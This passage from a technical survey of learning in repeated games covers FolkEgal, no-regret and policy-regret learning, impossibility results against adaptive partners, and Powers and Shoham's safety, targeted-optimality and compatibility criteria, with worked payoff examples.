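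FolkEgal uses these solutions to search for the egalitarian point. It first finds the best outcome for each player alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, treated as a game with a single state, these outcomes have the payoff pairs (4, 0) and (0, 4). It then picks the weight that makes the two pairs equally good. Here that weight is 1/2, and both pairs have a value of 2. Solving the joint problem with this weight gives (3, 3), which has a value of 3, so it replaces one of the two pairs. The search continues until it finds no improvement or reaches a set number of steps. If the egalitarian point lies between the last two pairs, the players alternate between them in the proportions that produce it on average. In Chicken the search stops immediately, because no outcome has a higher total than (4, 1) and (1, 4).

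The Security Game needs no search because the row player's best outcome, (1.00, 0.67), already gives the column player the larger gain and is therefore the egalitarian point.

At any stage of the search, the part of the feasible set that could still contain a better point lies inside a triangle. Each step at least halves the triangle's area, and a triangle of area A can hide an improvement of at most √(2A) in the smaller gain. If the area is A₀ at the start, the search comes within ε of the egalitarian point after at most

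T = log₂(2A₀/ε²)

steps, rounded up. For A₀ = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that makes 28 steps. The security levels and attack strategies are also approximate, because exact equilibria of stochastic games can require unlimited precision. FolkEgal's target is therefore an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game, the largest payoff, 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ).

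The published pseudocode can return strategies that are not an equilibrium in games without a mutual gain. If the smaller gain is no more than ε, it returns the two maximin strategies. In the example where player 2 always gets 0, these might be Top and Right, and player 1 could then gain 1 by switching to Bottom. Replacing player 1's maximin strategy with a best response would fix that example.

Munoz de Cote and Littman tried FolkEgal on five small grid games. Two players move around a grid at the same time, and the round ends when either reaches a goal worth 100. Both can score if they arrive together. Each move lowers a player's score by 1, or by 10 in the asymmetric game. The table compares FolkEgal with three other ways of computing strategies. Cautious players use maximin strategies, and optimistic players assume that their partner is trying to help. The fourth column shows correlated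 equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring it.

| Game | Cautious | Optimistic | Correlated equilibrium | FolkEgal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Coordination** | 0, 0 | 45.7, 45.7 | 82.8, 82.8 | 82.8, 82.8 |
| **Chicken** | 43.7, 43.7 | 42.7, 42.7 | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6, 83.6 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 46.5, 46.5 | 46.0, 46.0 | 46.5, 46.5 | 88.8, 88.8 |
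| **Compromise** | 0, 0 | −20, −20 | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7, 78.7 |
| **Asymmetric** | 0, 0 | −200, −200 | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2, 37.2 |

Cautious players do very badly in three of these games. A hostile partner could always block the goal, so a cautious player stands still to avoid the penalty for moving. Optimistic players do even worse in the game Compromise, where each expects the other to step aside, so they keep running into each other.

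In the grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can head for a shared goal in the centre or a private goal further away. In FolkEgal's solution, one player waits next to the shared goal until the other is about to reach its private goal, and both score together. The players swap roles from round to round because the one near the centre makes slightly fewer moves. This solution surprised Munoz de Cote and Littman, who had expected both players to use their private goals and keep the centre as a threat.

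In some games, FolkEgal's equilibrium isn't the best one for both players. In Chicken, one player gets 88.3 in the correlated solution and 83.6 in FolkEgal's. In the asymmetric game, the second player gets 42.1 in the correlated solution and 37.2 in FolkEgal's. The correlated solutions were also Nash equilibria in all five games, so a player who expected the better role would have a reason to hold out for it.

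### Why two players are easier than three

Nash equilibria of two-player games are much easier to compute when the game is repeated. In a single round, finding even one is PPAD-complete, which is strong evidence that no method is fast on all large games. Finding a good one seems even harder. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) notes that Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which neither payoff is negative. Conitzer and Sandholm later proved that it is also NP-hard to decide whether a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists.

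In the repeated game with average payoffs, a Pareto-optimal equilibrium always exists, and a linear program can find its payoffs. The program chooses the share of rounds that the players spend in each cell to maximise the sum of the two payoffs, subject to each player getting at least its security level. In a single round, the hard part is finding two mixed strategies that are best responses to each other. Threats remove the need for the players' actions in each round to meet this condition.

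With three players, the problem becomes hard again. To punish one player as harshly as possible, the other two must choose mixed strategies that work well together, even though each randomises separately. Borgs and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even to approximate how low they can hold the third player's payoff. Their proof uses a game based on colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Players 1 and 2 each name a point and a colour. Player 3 guesses a point, and wins if one of them named it or if their two answers can't belong to the same valid colouring. If the network has n points and a valid colouring exists, players 1 and 2 can hold player 3 to a 1/n chance of winning. If no valid colouring exists, player 3 can always do slightly better. Computing the harshest punishment would therefore determine whether the network has a valid colouring,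 which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

Looking for other equilibria of the repeated game doesn't avoid this problem. Borgs and colleagues take any two-player game and add a "kibitzer", who picks one of the players and suggests a different action. The kibitzer wins from that player whatever the player would have gained by switching. The two players can keep the kibitzer's payoff at zero only by playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A fast method for finding equilibria of repeated three-player games would therefore also find equilibria of single-round two-player games.

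This result depends on how much the players can coordinate. If the punishers can choose their random actions jointly, linear programming works again. When the players are programs with limited computing time and a memory of earlier rounds, the punishers can use public-key encryption to agree on random choices that the punished player can't predict, even if all their messages are public. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a polynomial-time algorithm can then find an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of players.

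### Partners who don't cooperate

The Littman–Stone algorithm computes an equilibrium but doesn't learn. It needs both players' payoffs at the start, and it guarantees a player its target payoff only if the partner uses the matching strategy.

Suppose a row player in the Security Game aims for (1.00, 0.67), but its partner always plays c. With one-round punishments, the row player gets 0 and 0.84 in alternate rounds and averages 0.42, half its security level. Crandall's guilt rule raises the average to 0.56. Punishing forever would raise the long-run average to 0.84, but only because the row player's attack strategy is also its maximin strategy. In Powers and Shoham's version of Chicken, a player who forever punishes a partner who always dares gets 0 in every round, though it could guarantee itself 1 by yielding.

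The partner might also be aiming for a different equilibrium. Crandall and Goodrich note that a self-interested player can sometimes earn more as a Bully than from the Nash bargaining solution, and argue that no single equilibrium should be every player's goal. Even players with the same target can fail to coordinate. If both plan to take turns daring in Chicken and each expects to go first, they crash in the first round. Each then concludes that the other broke the agreement, and punishes it by daring again.

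## No-regret learning: security against anyone, but not cooperation

Unlike the Littman–Stone algorithm, a no-regret learner doesn't need to know both players' payoffs or have a partner who plays the matching strategy. It records what each of its actions would have earned against the partner's past actions, and shifts towards the actions that would have earned the most. This guarantees its security level in the long run, but also makes it defect against a partner who would have rewarded cooperation.

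### A rule with low regret

Let aₜ and bₜ be the actions of the learner and the partner in round t. After T rounds, the learner's external regret is

R = max over a of Σ u₁(a, bₜ) − Σ u₁(aₜ, bₜ),

where both sums run over all T rounds. The first sum is the total payoff of the best single action, on the assumption that the partner would have played exactly the same actions anyway. An algorithm has "no regret" if R/T falls to zero or below as T grows, whatever the partner does. Instead of single actions, the learner can also compare itself with a list of ready-made strategies, which researchers call experts.

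Multiplicative weights is one of the best-known no-regret algorithms. Suppose the learner has K actions and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Every action starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the learner picks an action with probability proportional to its weight, sees the partner's action bₜ, and multiplies the weight of every action a by exp(η · u₁(a, bₜ)). The learning rate η is a small positive number that controls how quickly the weights change.

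The total weight gives a bound on the regret. If the best action would have earned G in total, its final weight is exp(ηG), and the total weight is at least that. In each round, the total weight grows by a factor of at most exp(ηgₜ + η²/8), where gₜ is the learner's expected payoff in that round. (This step uses Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities.) The total weight started at K, so

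ηG ≤ ln K + η Σ gₜ + η²T/8.

The expected regret, G − Σ gₜ, is therefore at most ln K/η + ηT/8. Setting η = √(8 ln K / T) minimizes this bound, making it √(T ln K / 2). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 59 in total, or 0.006 per round.

A learner that sees only its own payoff can't update all the weights in this way. A variant called Exp3 instead estimates the payoff of every action. Its estimate for the chosen action is the payoff received divided by the probability of choosing that action, and its estimate for every other action is zero. Averaged over the learner's random choice, the estimate is correct for every action. The regret still grows only with √T, though it is larger when there are many actions.

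### From low regret to the security level

Suppose the learner had used its maximin strategy in every round. It would have expected to earn at least v₁ per round, whatever the partner did. The total for a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the totals for its actions, so the best single action would have earned at least as much, v₁T or more. The learner's own total is the best action's total minus R. Therefore

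average payoff ≥ v₁ − R/T,

and as R/T vanishes, the learner's average rises to at least its security level. The learner never has to compute v₁, or even to know its payoffs in advance. It can also take advantage of a partner who plays badly or generously. If the column player in the Security Game always plays d, a no-regret row player learns to play b and averages close to 1.00, while a maximin player stays at 0.84.

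The learner's total can still fall short of v₁T by an amount that grows with √T. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cuts this shortfall to a constant. Its algorithm plays a no-regret strategy with probability α and a safe strategy, such as maximin, the rest of the time. At first α is 1/B, where B is a bound on the regret of the no-regret part, so the learner risks losing only about 1 relative to the safe strategy. If the safe strategy falls far enough behind the best alternative, the learner doubles α and restarts the no-regret part. By then the learner has gained at least 1 over the safe strategy, and it now risks 2. In the next stage it risks 4, after gaining at least 3 in total. The expected loss relative to the safe strategy therefore never exceeds 1, while the regret relative to the best strategy grows only slightly faster than √T.

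This works even for a learner that sees only its own payoffs, as long as the safe strategy gives every action some minimum probability. In Aumann's game, the row player's maximin strategy plays Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, so it meets this condition. Payoffs in that game range from 0 to 6 instead of 0 to 1, so the row player would expect a total payoff of at least 3T − 6 against any partner, and its average would approach 6 against a partner who always plays Left.

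In Chicken the maximin strategy is always to yield. A learner that doesn't know the payoff from daring has to take a risk to find out, and Lattimore proved in 2015 that such a learner can't have both guarantees when the safe strategy is a single action. It can have both if it knows its own payoffs and sees its partner's actions, using an algorithm that Even-Dar and colleagues published in 2008 and Müller and colleagues built on.

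### The cost of ignoring the partner's reactions

Crandall works through a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat. Mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, and mutual defection gives each 0.2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0.

A learner that always cooperates with tit-for-tat averages 0.6 over 20 rounds. Tit-for-tat also cooperates in every round, and defecting against those same 20 actions would have earned 1 per round, so the learner's average regret is 0.4. A learner that always defects gets 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 19, for an average of 0.24. Cooperating against the same actions would have earned less, so its regret is zero despite its much lower payoff.

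Whatever the other player does in a round, cooperating gives the learner a payoff at least 0.2 lower than defecting would, so each cooperative round adds at least 0.2 to its regret relative to constant defection. The share of rounds in which a no-regret learner cooperates must therefore approach zero against any partner. De Farias and Megiddo remark in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* that such a player would very much regret its choice of algorithm on learning that its partner had been playing tit-for-tat.

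Low regret sometimes goes with higher payoffs. Crandall also ran six learning algorithms in the Prisoner's Dilemma against four adaptive partners for 1,000 rounds. The algorithms with lower regret tended to earn more against three of the partners, but those with higher regret earned substantially more against the fourth, a learner that adjusts its behaviour to an aspiration level.

Having no regret rules out only the good outcomes in which a player could gain within the round by switching actions, such as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also rules out (b, d) in the Security Game, because the column player could gain 0.33 by switching. Two no-regret learners in that game end up at (a, c) and get exactly their security levels.

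By contrast, neither player has any regret when they take turns daring in Powers and Shoham's Chicken. Each player dares in half the rounds and averages 2.5. Against the other player's actions, always daring would have averaged 2 and always yielding 1.5.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) proves that for any such pattern there are two algorithms that reach it together and still have no regret against anyone else. Each follows an agreed schedule. If the partner deviates from it too often, the algorithm switches permanently to ordinary no-regret learning. In Chicken, such a pair would reach the Pareto-optimal payoffs (2.5, 2.5), and each player would keep its security level of 1 against a stranger. But the two algorithms must start with the same schedule, so the result doesn't help two strangers find one.

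### Policy regret and the secret sequence

Powers and Shoham responded to the weakness of regret with three separate criteria for a learner. Other researchers changed the definition of regret. Policy regret, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari defined in 2012, takes the partner's reactions into account:

policy regret = max over e of (total payoff if the learner had followed e from the start) − (actual total payoff).

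Here e ranges over the learner's experts, and the partner responds to e as it actually would have. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation has zero policy regret, and constant defection has an average policy regret of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. Crandall scores algorithms with a slightly more general version of this measure, called "disappointment".

A learner with vanishing policy regret, whose experts included both a maximin strategy and tit-for-tat, would do at least as well as each of them against any partner. But a learner can't replay the game to see how the partner would have reacted to different moves, and no learner can keep its policy regret low against every partner.

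De Farias and Megiddo show this with a version of Matching Pennies, and Crandall adapts their argument to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the partner has a secret sequence of 100 actions. It cooperates for the first 100 rounds, whatever the learner does. After that, it cooperates forever if the learner's first 100 actions matched the sequence exactly, and defects forever if they didn't.

A strategy that plays the secret sequence and then always defects earns close to 1 per round in a long game. But the partner gives no hints during the opening, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A learner that guesses at random succeeds with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and for any learner, the partner can choose a sequence that the learner plays with at most that probability. After a wrong opening, the learner can earn at most 0.2 per round, its security level, so its average policy regret is about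 0.8.

This proof by example uses one game and one very odd partner. The same construction works in any game where the learner has at least two actions, because a partner can reward the right opening by playing its part of the learner's favourite outcome and punish every other opening by playing its attack strategy. The proof does not show how common such partners are.

The argument also depends on the number of experts. A learner with N experts, each with a different opening, can pick one at random and be right with probability 1/N. With fewer experts, it therefore loses less in this comparison, but only because it compares itself with fewer strategies.

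*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example with two experts. Each player has two actions that can match, and the learner gets 2 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The partner also has a safe action that gives the learner 1 whatever the learner does. One possible partner plays its first action until the learner fails to match it, then plays safe forever. Another does the same with its second action. Whichever of the two actions the learner opens with, it matches one of these partners and makes the other play safe forever. The best the learner can do against both is to choose between the actions by coin toss and keep playing the one it chose, for an expected average of 1.5 when 2 was available.

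### Partners who forgive

Both examples involve partners who never forgive a mistake. De Farias and Megiddo instead consider "flexible" partners. Against a flexible partner, if the learner keeps following any one expert, its average payoff converges at some minimum speed to a value that doesn't depend on earlier play. Tit-for-tat is flexible towards both constant cooperation and constant defection because it reacts only to the previous round.

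The Strategic Experts Algorithm follows an expert for several rounds at a time to see how the partner reacts. In phase i, it tries a random expert with probability 1/i, and otherwise uses the expert with the highest average payoff so far. The nth time it chooses a given expert, it follows that expert for n rounds.

Against a flexible partner, the algorithm's long-run average payoff is at least that of the best expert. If one of its experts always cooperates, it learns to cooperate with tit-for-tat. Against any partner, its long-run average payoff is at least what each expert averaged in the phases when the algorithm used it. Including a maximin expert therefore guarantees the learner its security level.

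Many learning algorithms are not flexible. Loftin and Oliehoek give the example of fictitious play, in which a player responds to the overall frequency of its partner's past actions. If the learner has played one action for 1,000 rounds, it may need to play another for more than 1,000 rounds before such a partner changes its response, so no fixed trial length is enough. Crandall notes that EEE, a later algorithm by de Farias and Megiddo, is not flexible either, so the guarantee doesn't cover two copies of it playing each other.

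Loftin and Oliehoek therefore ask whether forgiveness alone is enough, without a limit on how long it takes, and prove that it is not. They call a partner "open-ended" if committing permanently to an expert always leads to the same long-run average, whatever happened before. Fictitious play is open-ended in games where the players have identical payoffs. The proof uses a game in which each player has N actions and the learner gets 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise.

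If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner can play at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. After that, the partner matches only the action the learner was least likely to choose. The learner will probably earn about 1/N per round, when it could have earned 1.

A learner that keeps switching can do just as badly. The partner knows the learner's algorithm, so it can predict how long the learner will stay with its current action. It plays at random for at least that long and then starts to match. The learner would earn 1 in the long run if it persisted with any action, but it nearly always switches too early.

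Other learners may or may not settle, so Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two arguments to prove that, for every learning algorithm, some open-ended partner causes an average policy regret of nearly ½((N − 2)/N)² or more. This bound is 0.32 for N = 10 actions and approaches 1/2 as N grows.

These partners know the learner's algorithm and use that knowledge to avoid coordinating. If they also wanted to match, they would hurt themselves by doing this. In the general case, the partner's strategy may not even be computable, and it is still unknown whether a computable learner could succeed against every computable open-ended partner. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest studying partners that adapt only in ways that make sense given their beliefs about the learner.

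### Partners whose memory fades

Another way round the impossibility is to limit what the players remember. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, define Repeated Policy Regret as

max over σ′ of U(σ′, τ) − U(σ, τ),

where U is the learner's total expected payoff, σ is the learner's sequence of strategies (one for each round), and τ is the partner's. Each strategy is a rule that maps histories to actions. Replacing σ with σ′ leaves the partner's rules alone, but it changes the history and so may change the partner's actions. If two tit-for-tat players meet in Crandall's Prisoner's Dilemma, each has an external regret of 0.4 per round. Its Repeated Policy Regret is at most 0.4 for the whole game, because the only profitable change is to defect in the last round.

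Without restrictions, this regret can grow in proportion to T. Liu and colleagues prove that, to prevent this, the alternative strategies in σ′ must change slowly over time. Otherwise, the best alternative in a coin-guessing game would use hindsight to guess every toss correctly. They also prove that neither the alternatives nor the partner's strategy can react in arbitrarily different ways to every history.

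Liu and colleagues require the partner's memory to fade. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probabilities the partner gives to any action after them may differ by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γᴸ⁺¹), for some γ below 1. Remembering only the last round isn't a strong enough restriction, because the partner could choose between cooperation and defection in response to the learner's opening move, then repeat its own previous action forever. It could then punish the learner forever for a move it no longer remembers.

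They propose three algorithms:

- One minimises the regret directly, with the help of a subroutine that solves a difficult optimisation problem. It needs no conditions beyond slowly changing alternatives and fading memory, but the subroutine may be impossible to run in a reasonable time.
- Another minimises a "local" regret, which considers changing the learner's strategy in only one round at a time. This makes each update a simple gradient step, although the cost grows exponentially with the number of past rounds it uses.
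- The third treats the last few rounds as the state of a stochastic game and optimises how often each combination of state and actions occurs. It requires a partner that changes its strategy slowly and always gives each action some minimum probability.

With two players, the guarantee for the local algorithm needs γ to be at most 1/8, so the history can shift the probability of any of the partner's actions by at most 1/15. A partner resembling tit-for-tat could cooperate with probability 8/15 after cooperation and 7/15 after defection, so defecting would bring little punishment. The third algorithm's guarantee is more useful because it covers a tit-for-tat player that makes occasional mistakes. However, both algorithms use the partner's action probabilities after every possible recent history, but a player normally sees only the partner's actions.

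Liu and colleagues tested the local algorithm in self-play on a Stag Hunt.

| | Column player hunts hare | Column player hunts stag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row player hunts hare** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.1 |
| **Row player hunts stag** | 0.1, 0.8 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each player can guarantee 0.5 by choosing Hare, and (Hare, Hare) is an equilibrium that gives each player that amount. (Stag, Stag) is also an equilibrium and gives each player twice as much. Liu and colleagues did 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, with 100,000 updates per run and memories of one, two or three rounds. They report that minimising local regret led the players to the better equilibrium more often. This is encouraging, but the game is an easier test than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who expects its partner to choose Stag has no incentive to choose Hare.

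### Pareto-optimal learning algorithms

A learner could also judge algorithms by what they earn against partners who know how to respond to them. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies a learner that knows its own payoffs but not its partner's, and commits to an algorithm. The partner knows the algorithm and plays its best long-run response. One algorithm dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much for every payoff function the partner might have, and strictly more for some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

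When applied to an algorithm, "Pareto-optimal" refers to a comparison of one player's payoffs against different possible partners, rather than a comparison between two players' payoffs, as it does for an outcome.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that in large classes of games, other algorithms dominate the follow-the-regularized-leader family, which includes multiplicative weights. Algorithms in this family favour the action with the best record so far, so a partner can build up a misleading record and then change its behaviour. In one case, from earlier work by Braverman and colleagues, an auctioneer can exploit a bidder that uses such an algorithm and leave it with no net gain.

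A stronger condition, no swap regret, prevents this. Swap regret measures how much more the learner could have earned by replacing all its uses of each action with some other action. Suppose a partner plays x and y equally often, and the learner always answers x with A and y with B, earning 1 each time. A earns 0 against y, B earns 0 against x, and a third action C earns 2 against x but −5 against y. No single action played throughout would have beaten the learner's average of 1, so it has no external regret. But playing C whenever it played A would have raised the average to 1.5, so its swap regret is 0.5 per round.

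No algorithm dominates a no-swap-regret algorithm. Except in some degenerate games, all no-swap-regret algorithms also let the partner bring about exactly the same set of long-run average outcomes.

Yet in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an algorithm with no swap regret almost always defects. In Powers and Shoham's version, it earns 1 from an ordinary partner, while an algorithm that offered mutual cooperation and punished defection could earn 3. The second algorithm doesn't dominate the first, because a partner may like mutual cooperation best but prefer to cooperate even when the other player defects. Against this partner, the defecting learner earns 4 and the one that offers mutual cooperation earns 3. A Pareto-optimal algorithm can therefore lead two ordinary players to an outcome that is worse for both than mutual cooperation.

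A stronger regret guarantee can also lower a learner's payoff. Brown and colleagues show that in some games, a player facing a learner with no swap regret does at least as well, and sometimes better, by guaranteeing only no external regret. They also find that in almost every game without a pure equilibrium, at least one of two no-swap-regret learners could do significantly better by switching to a fixed mixed strategy that takes the other's best response into account. Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, prove a similar result for fictitious play and for regret matching, which chooses actions in proportion to their past regret. If a player abandons either algorithm while its partner keeps using it, the factor by which its payoff can increase has no upper bound across all games. Bajaj, Das and colleagues remedy this by adding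 a punishment phase, much as Littman and Stone do.

Pareto-optimality doesn't guarantee security. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a learner is Pareto-optimal if it plays its part of its favourite outcome in every round. In the Security Game, the row player would then always play b, which guarantees it 0, although it could guarantee 0.84. Any algorithm with a higher guarantee than always playing b earns less than b does against some partner who would have answered b with d.

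## The three criteria of Powers and Shoham, and algorithms that meet them

A learner can miss out on cooperation if it stays safe against everyone, and it can earn less than its security level if it always plays its part of a good outcome. Powers and Shoham proposed in 2004 that a learner's target should depend on its partner. It should earn nearly as much as possible against a class of partners that the designer picks in advance, a reasonable equilibrium payoff against a copy of itself, and at least its security level against anyone else. It is hard to avoid restricting the class, because Loftin and Oliehoek later proved that every learner does badly against some adaptive partner.

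### What the criteria replaced

Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso had earlier proposed two requirements for a learner. "Rationality" means that if the partner settles on a stationary strategy, which uses the same probabilities in every round regardless of history, the learner settles on a best response. "Convergence" means that the learner settles on a stationary strategy. No learner can converge against every partner and still be rational, so Bowling and Veloso concentrated on convergence in self-play. If two copies of an algorithm that meets both requirements play each other, they end up at a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Their algorithm, WoLF-IGA, meets both requirements in two-player games with two actions each, provided that it has access to the partner's probabilities and can adjust its own in infinitely small steps.

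Conitzer and Sandholm removed these restrictions in *AWESOME* (2003), which stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". Every copy of AWESOME computes the same equilibrium of the stage game and starts by playing its part. After each block of rounds, it compares each player's action frequencies with the equilibrium probabilities. If they differ too much, AWESOME picks an action at random and repeats it, switching at the end of a block if another action would have done significantly better. If any player's frequencies then change too much from one block to the next, AWESOME discards its history and starts again. It applies these tests to its own actions too, so that two copies always restart together.

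The blocks grow longer and the tests become stricter over time. If the blocks grow fast enough, every restart has a positive chance of being the last, so AWESOME eventually stops restarting with probability 1. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that it then plays a best response if its partner is stationary, or an equilibrium if it is playing copies of itself.

Powers and Shoham objected that rationality and convergence concern how a learner plays, while what matters is its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two learners that meet both requirements must end up defecting and getting 1 each, although two tit-for-tat players get 3 each. In Chicken, the requirements rule out taking turns. They also apply only in the limit, so a learner could take any number of rounds to meet them. Finally, they guarantee nothing against a partner that keeps changing its strategy. Such a partner can make AWESOME return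 repeatedly to its equilibrium strategy, which may guarantee less than the security level, as in Aumann's game.

Conitzer and Sandholm described their two properties as minimal and gave reasons for settling on an equilibrium of the stage game. Such equilibria are simple, always exist, and remain equilibria whether players care about average payoffs or give more weight to early rounds. These are good reasons if the purpose is to find an equilibrium. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) argue in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that researchers had been mixing up several purposes. Some wanted to compute equilibria, others to describe how people learn, and others to design an agent that earns a lot among independent agents. For the last purpose, they argue, convergence has no value in itself. Their example is a 2005 rock-paper-scissors championship in Toronto. Choosing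 each throw with equal probability is the game's only equilibrium, but the winner claimed to have won by reading opponents' minds.

### The criteria

For any positive ε and δ, Powers and Shoham require a learning time T₀ after which the learner's average payoff meets each of these conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Targeted optimality: against any partner in the chosen class, the average is at least V − ε, where V is the expected average payoff of a best response to that partner.
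- Compatibility: in self-play, the average is at least W − ε, where W is the player's lowest payoff in any undominated equilibrium.
- Safety: against any partner, the average is at least the player's security level minus ε.

T₀ must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of cells in the payoff table and the largest difference between payoffs. This rules out algorithms that meet the conditions only after an impractically long time.

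Each condition is easy to meet alone. A maximin strategy is safe, for example, and fictitious play learns a best response to any stationary partner. Meeting them together is harder because the learner doesn't know which kind of partner it has, and the moves that would reveal this can lower its payoff.

In Chicken, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Security Game, compatibility requires no more than safety, because a player's worst undominated equilibrium payoff is only its security level of 1. The table compares the required payoff with the egalitarian point in the games described earlier.

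| Game | Security level | Compatibility requires | Egalitarian point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Security Game, row player | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Security Game, column player | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Compatibility requires more than safety only in the Stag Hunt. In that game, the equilibrium in which both players hunt stag dominates the other equilibria, so a learner can't achieve compatibility by always hunting hare.

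Considering equilibria of the repeated game instead would not help in Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the lowest payoff in an undominated equilibrium is still 1 in both games. In repeated Chicken, (1, 4) is still an undominated equilibrium payoff pair. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the players could spend a third of the rounds on mutual cooperation and the rest on the cell with payoffs (0, 4), for an average of (1, 11/3), which no feasible pair dominates. The weakness comes from taking the lowest payoff in a set of equilibria that may favour either player.

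*Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) changed the wording to require the payoff of "some" undominated equilibrium. For a single player the requirement is the same, since a payoff that matches some equilibrium is at least as high as the lowest. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) made the substantial change. Its "auto-compatibility" criterion requires the average payoffs in self-play to be a Pareto-optimal outcome of the whole game. Two copies may no longer defect forever in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in Chicken their payoffs must total 5. But (4, 1) in every round of Chicken is still acceptable, so one of the two players may get only its security level.

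### MetaStrategy

Powers and Shoham's first algorithm, MetaStrategy, targets stationary partners. It combines a best response, a maximin strategy and a version of Bully that can use mixed strategies. The game below, in which Down is always better than Up for the row player, shows why mixing helps.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

If the row player always plays Down, a column player who learns will choose Left, and the payoffs are (2, 1). If the row player always plays Up, as ordinary Bully does, the column player will learn to choose Right, and the payoffs are (3, 2). If the row player plays Up only a third of the time, Right is still a best response. The row player then averages 3.67, and the column player averages 2/3, which is its security level. Shoham and colleagues use the game to argue that learning can't be separated from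 teaching, because a player's actions also affect what its partner learns.

MetaStrategy works as follows:

1. It plays the mixed version of Bully for a fixed number of rounds.
2. It continues for a second period. If its recent average falls short of Bully's target, then in each round it switches, with a small probability, to a best response to the partner's record so far.
3. It compares the partner's action frequencies at the start with the most recent ones. If they are close, it treats the partner as stationary and adopts a best response to the full record. If they differ but Bully is meeting its target, it keeps Bully. Otherwise it responds to the partner's recent actions and updates that response as play goes on.
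4. For the rest of the game, it regularly checks its average payoff and plays maximin whenever the average drops too far below its security level.

The random switch in step 2 is there for self-play. Two copies playing Chicken both start by daring, and they crash every round until one of them switches to a best response and yields. The other now gets 4 per round, so it keeps daring. Play settles at (4, 1) or (1, 4), and the player who yielded gets the 1 that compatibility requires.

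The learning time is proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the largest difference between payoffs, so halving ε makes it eight times as long. In Chicken, where b is 4, the formula gives 1.28 million for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, before multiplying by an unstated constant. Powers and Shoham state the proportionality as a theorem but leave out the proof, which they describe as a long series of applications of Hoeffding's inequality.

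MetaStrategy can meet all three criteria and still miss an easy chance to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bully defects, because the partner's best response to any stationary strategy is to defect. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then copies these defections, so its record looks stationary. MetaStrategy responds by defecting forever and averages 1, when it could have averaged 3 by cooperating. This doesn't violate targeted optimality, because tit-for-tat isn't stationary and so isn't in the chosen class.

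### Partners who remember k rounds

In 2005, Powers and Shoham enlarged the class to partners whose action probabilities depend only on the last k rounds. Tit-for-tat belongs to this class with k = 1. So does the grim strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. One round of memory is enough because the strategy always defects if it defected in the previous round.

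Grim makes the original form of targeted optimality impossible to meet. Suppose the partner either plays grim or always cooperates. The best response to grim is to keep cooperating, which earns 3 per round, while the best response to a partner who always cooperates is to keep defecting, which earns 4. The two partners behave identically until the learner defects, and after that the learner can't get more than 1 per round against grim.

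Powers and Shoham suggest two solutions. The designer can exclude partners like grim by requiring that partners either respond only to the learner's actions or give every action a positive probability after every history. Alternatively, the designer can set the target to the best average still available after any opening moves. Against grim, this lowers the target from 3 to 1, so a learner that ends cooperation in its first round still counts as successful.

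Their algorithm for this class, Manipulator, keeps the structure of MetaStrategy but replaces two components. It records what the partner did after every history of length k and computes the best response to those records. In place of Bully, it uses a version of Godfather with mixed strategies, in which a single round of punishment is enough to deter any deviation.

Mixing allows offers that the original Godfather could not make. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player could cooperate with probability 0.4 and demand that its partner always cooperate. The partner would average 1.2, which is above its security level of 1. If it defected, it would expect 2.2 in that round and 0 in the next, when it had to cooperate while being punished, for a total below the 2.4 it would expect from complying in both rounds. The first player would average 3.6 if its partner complied.

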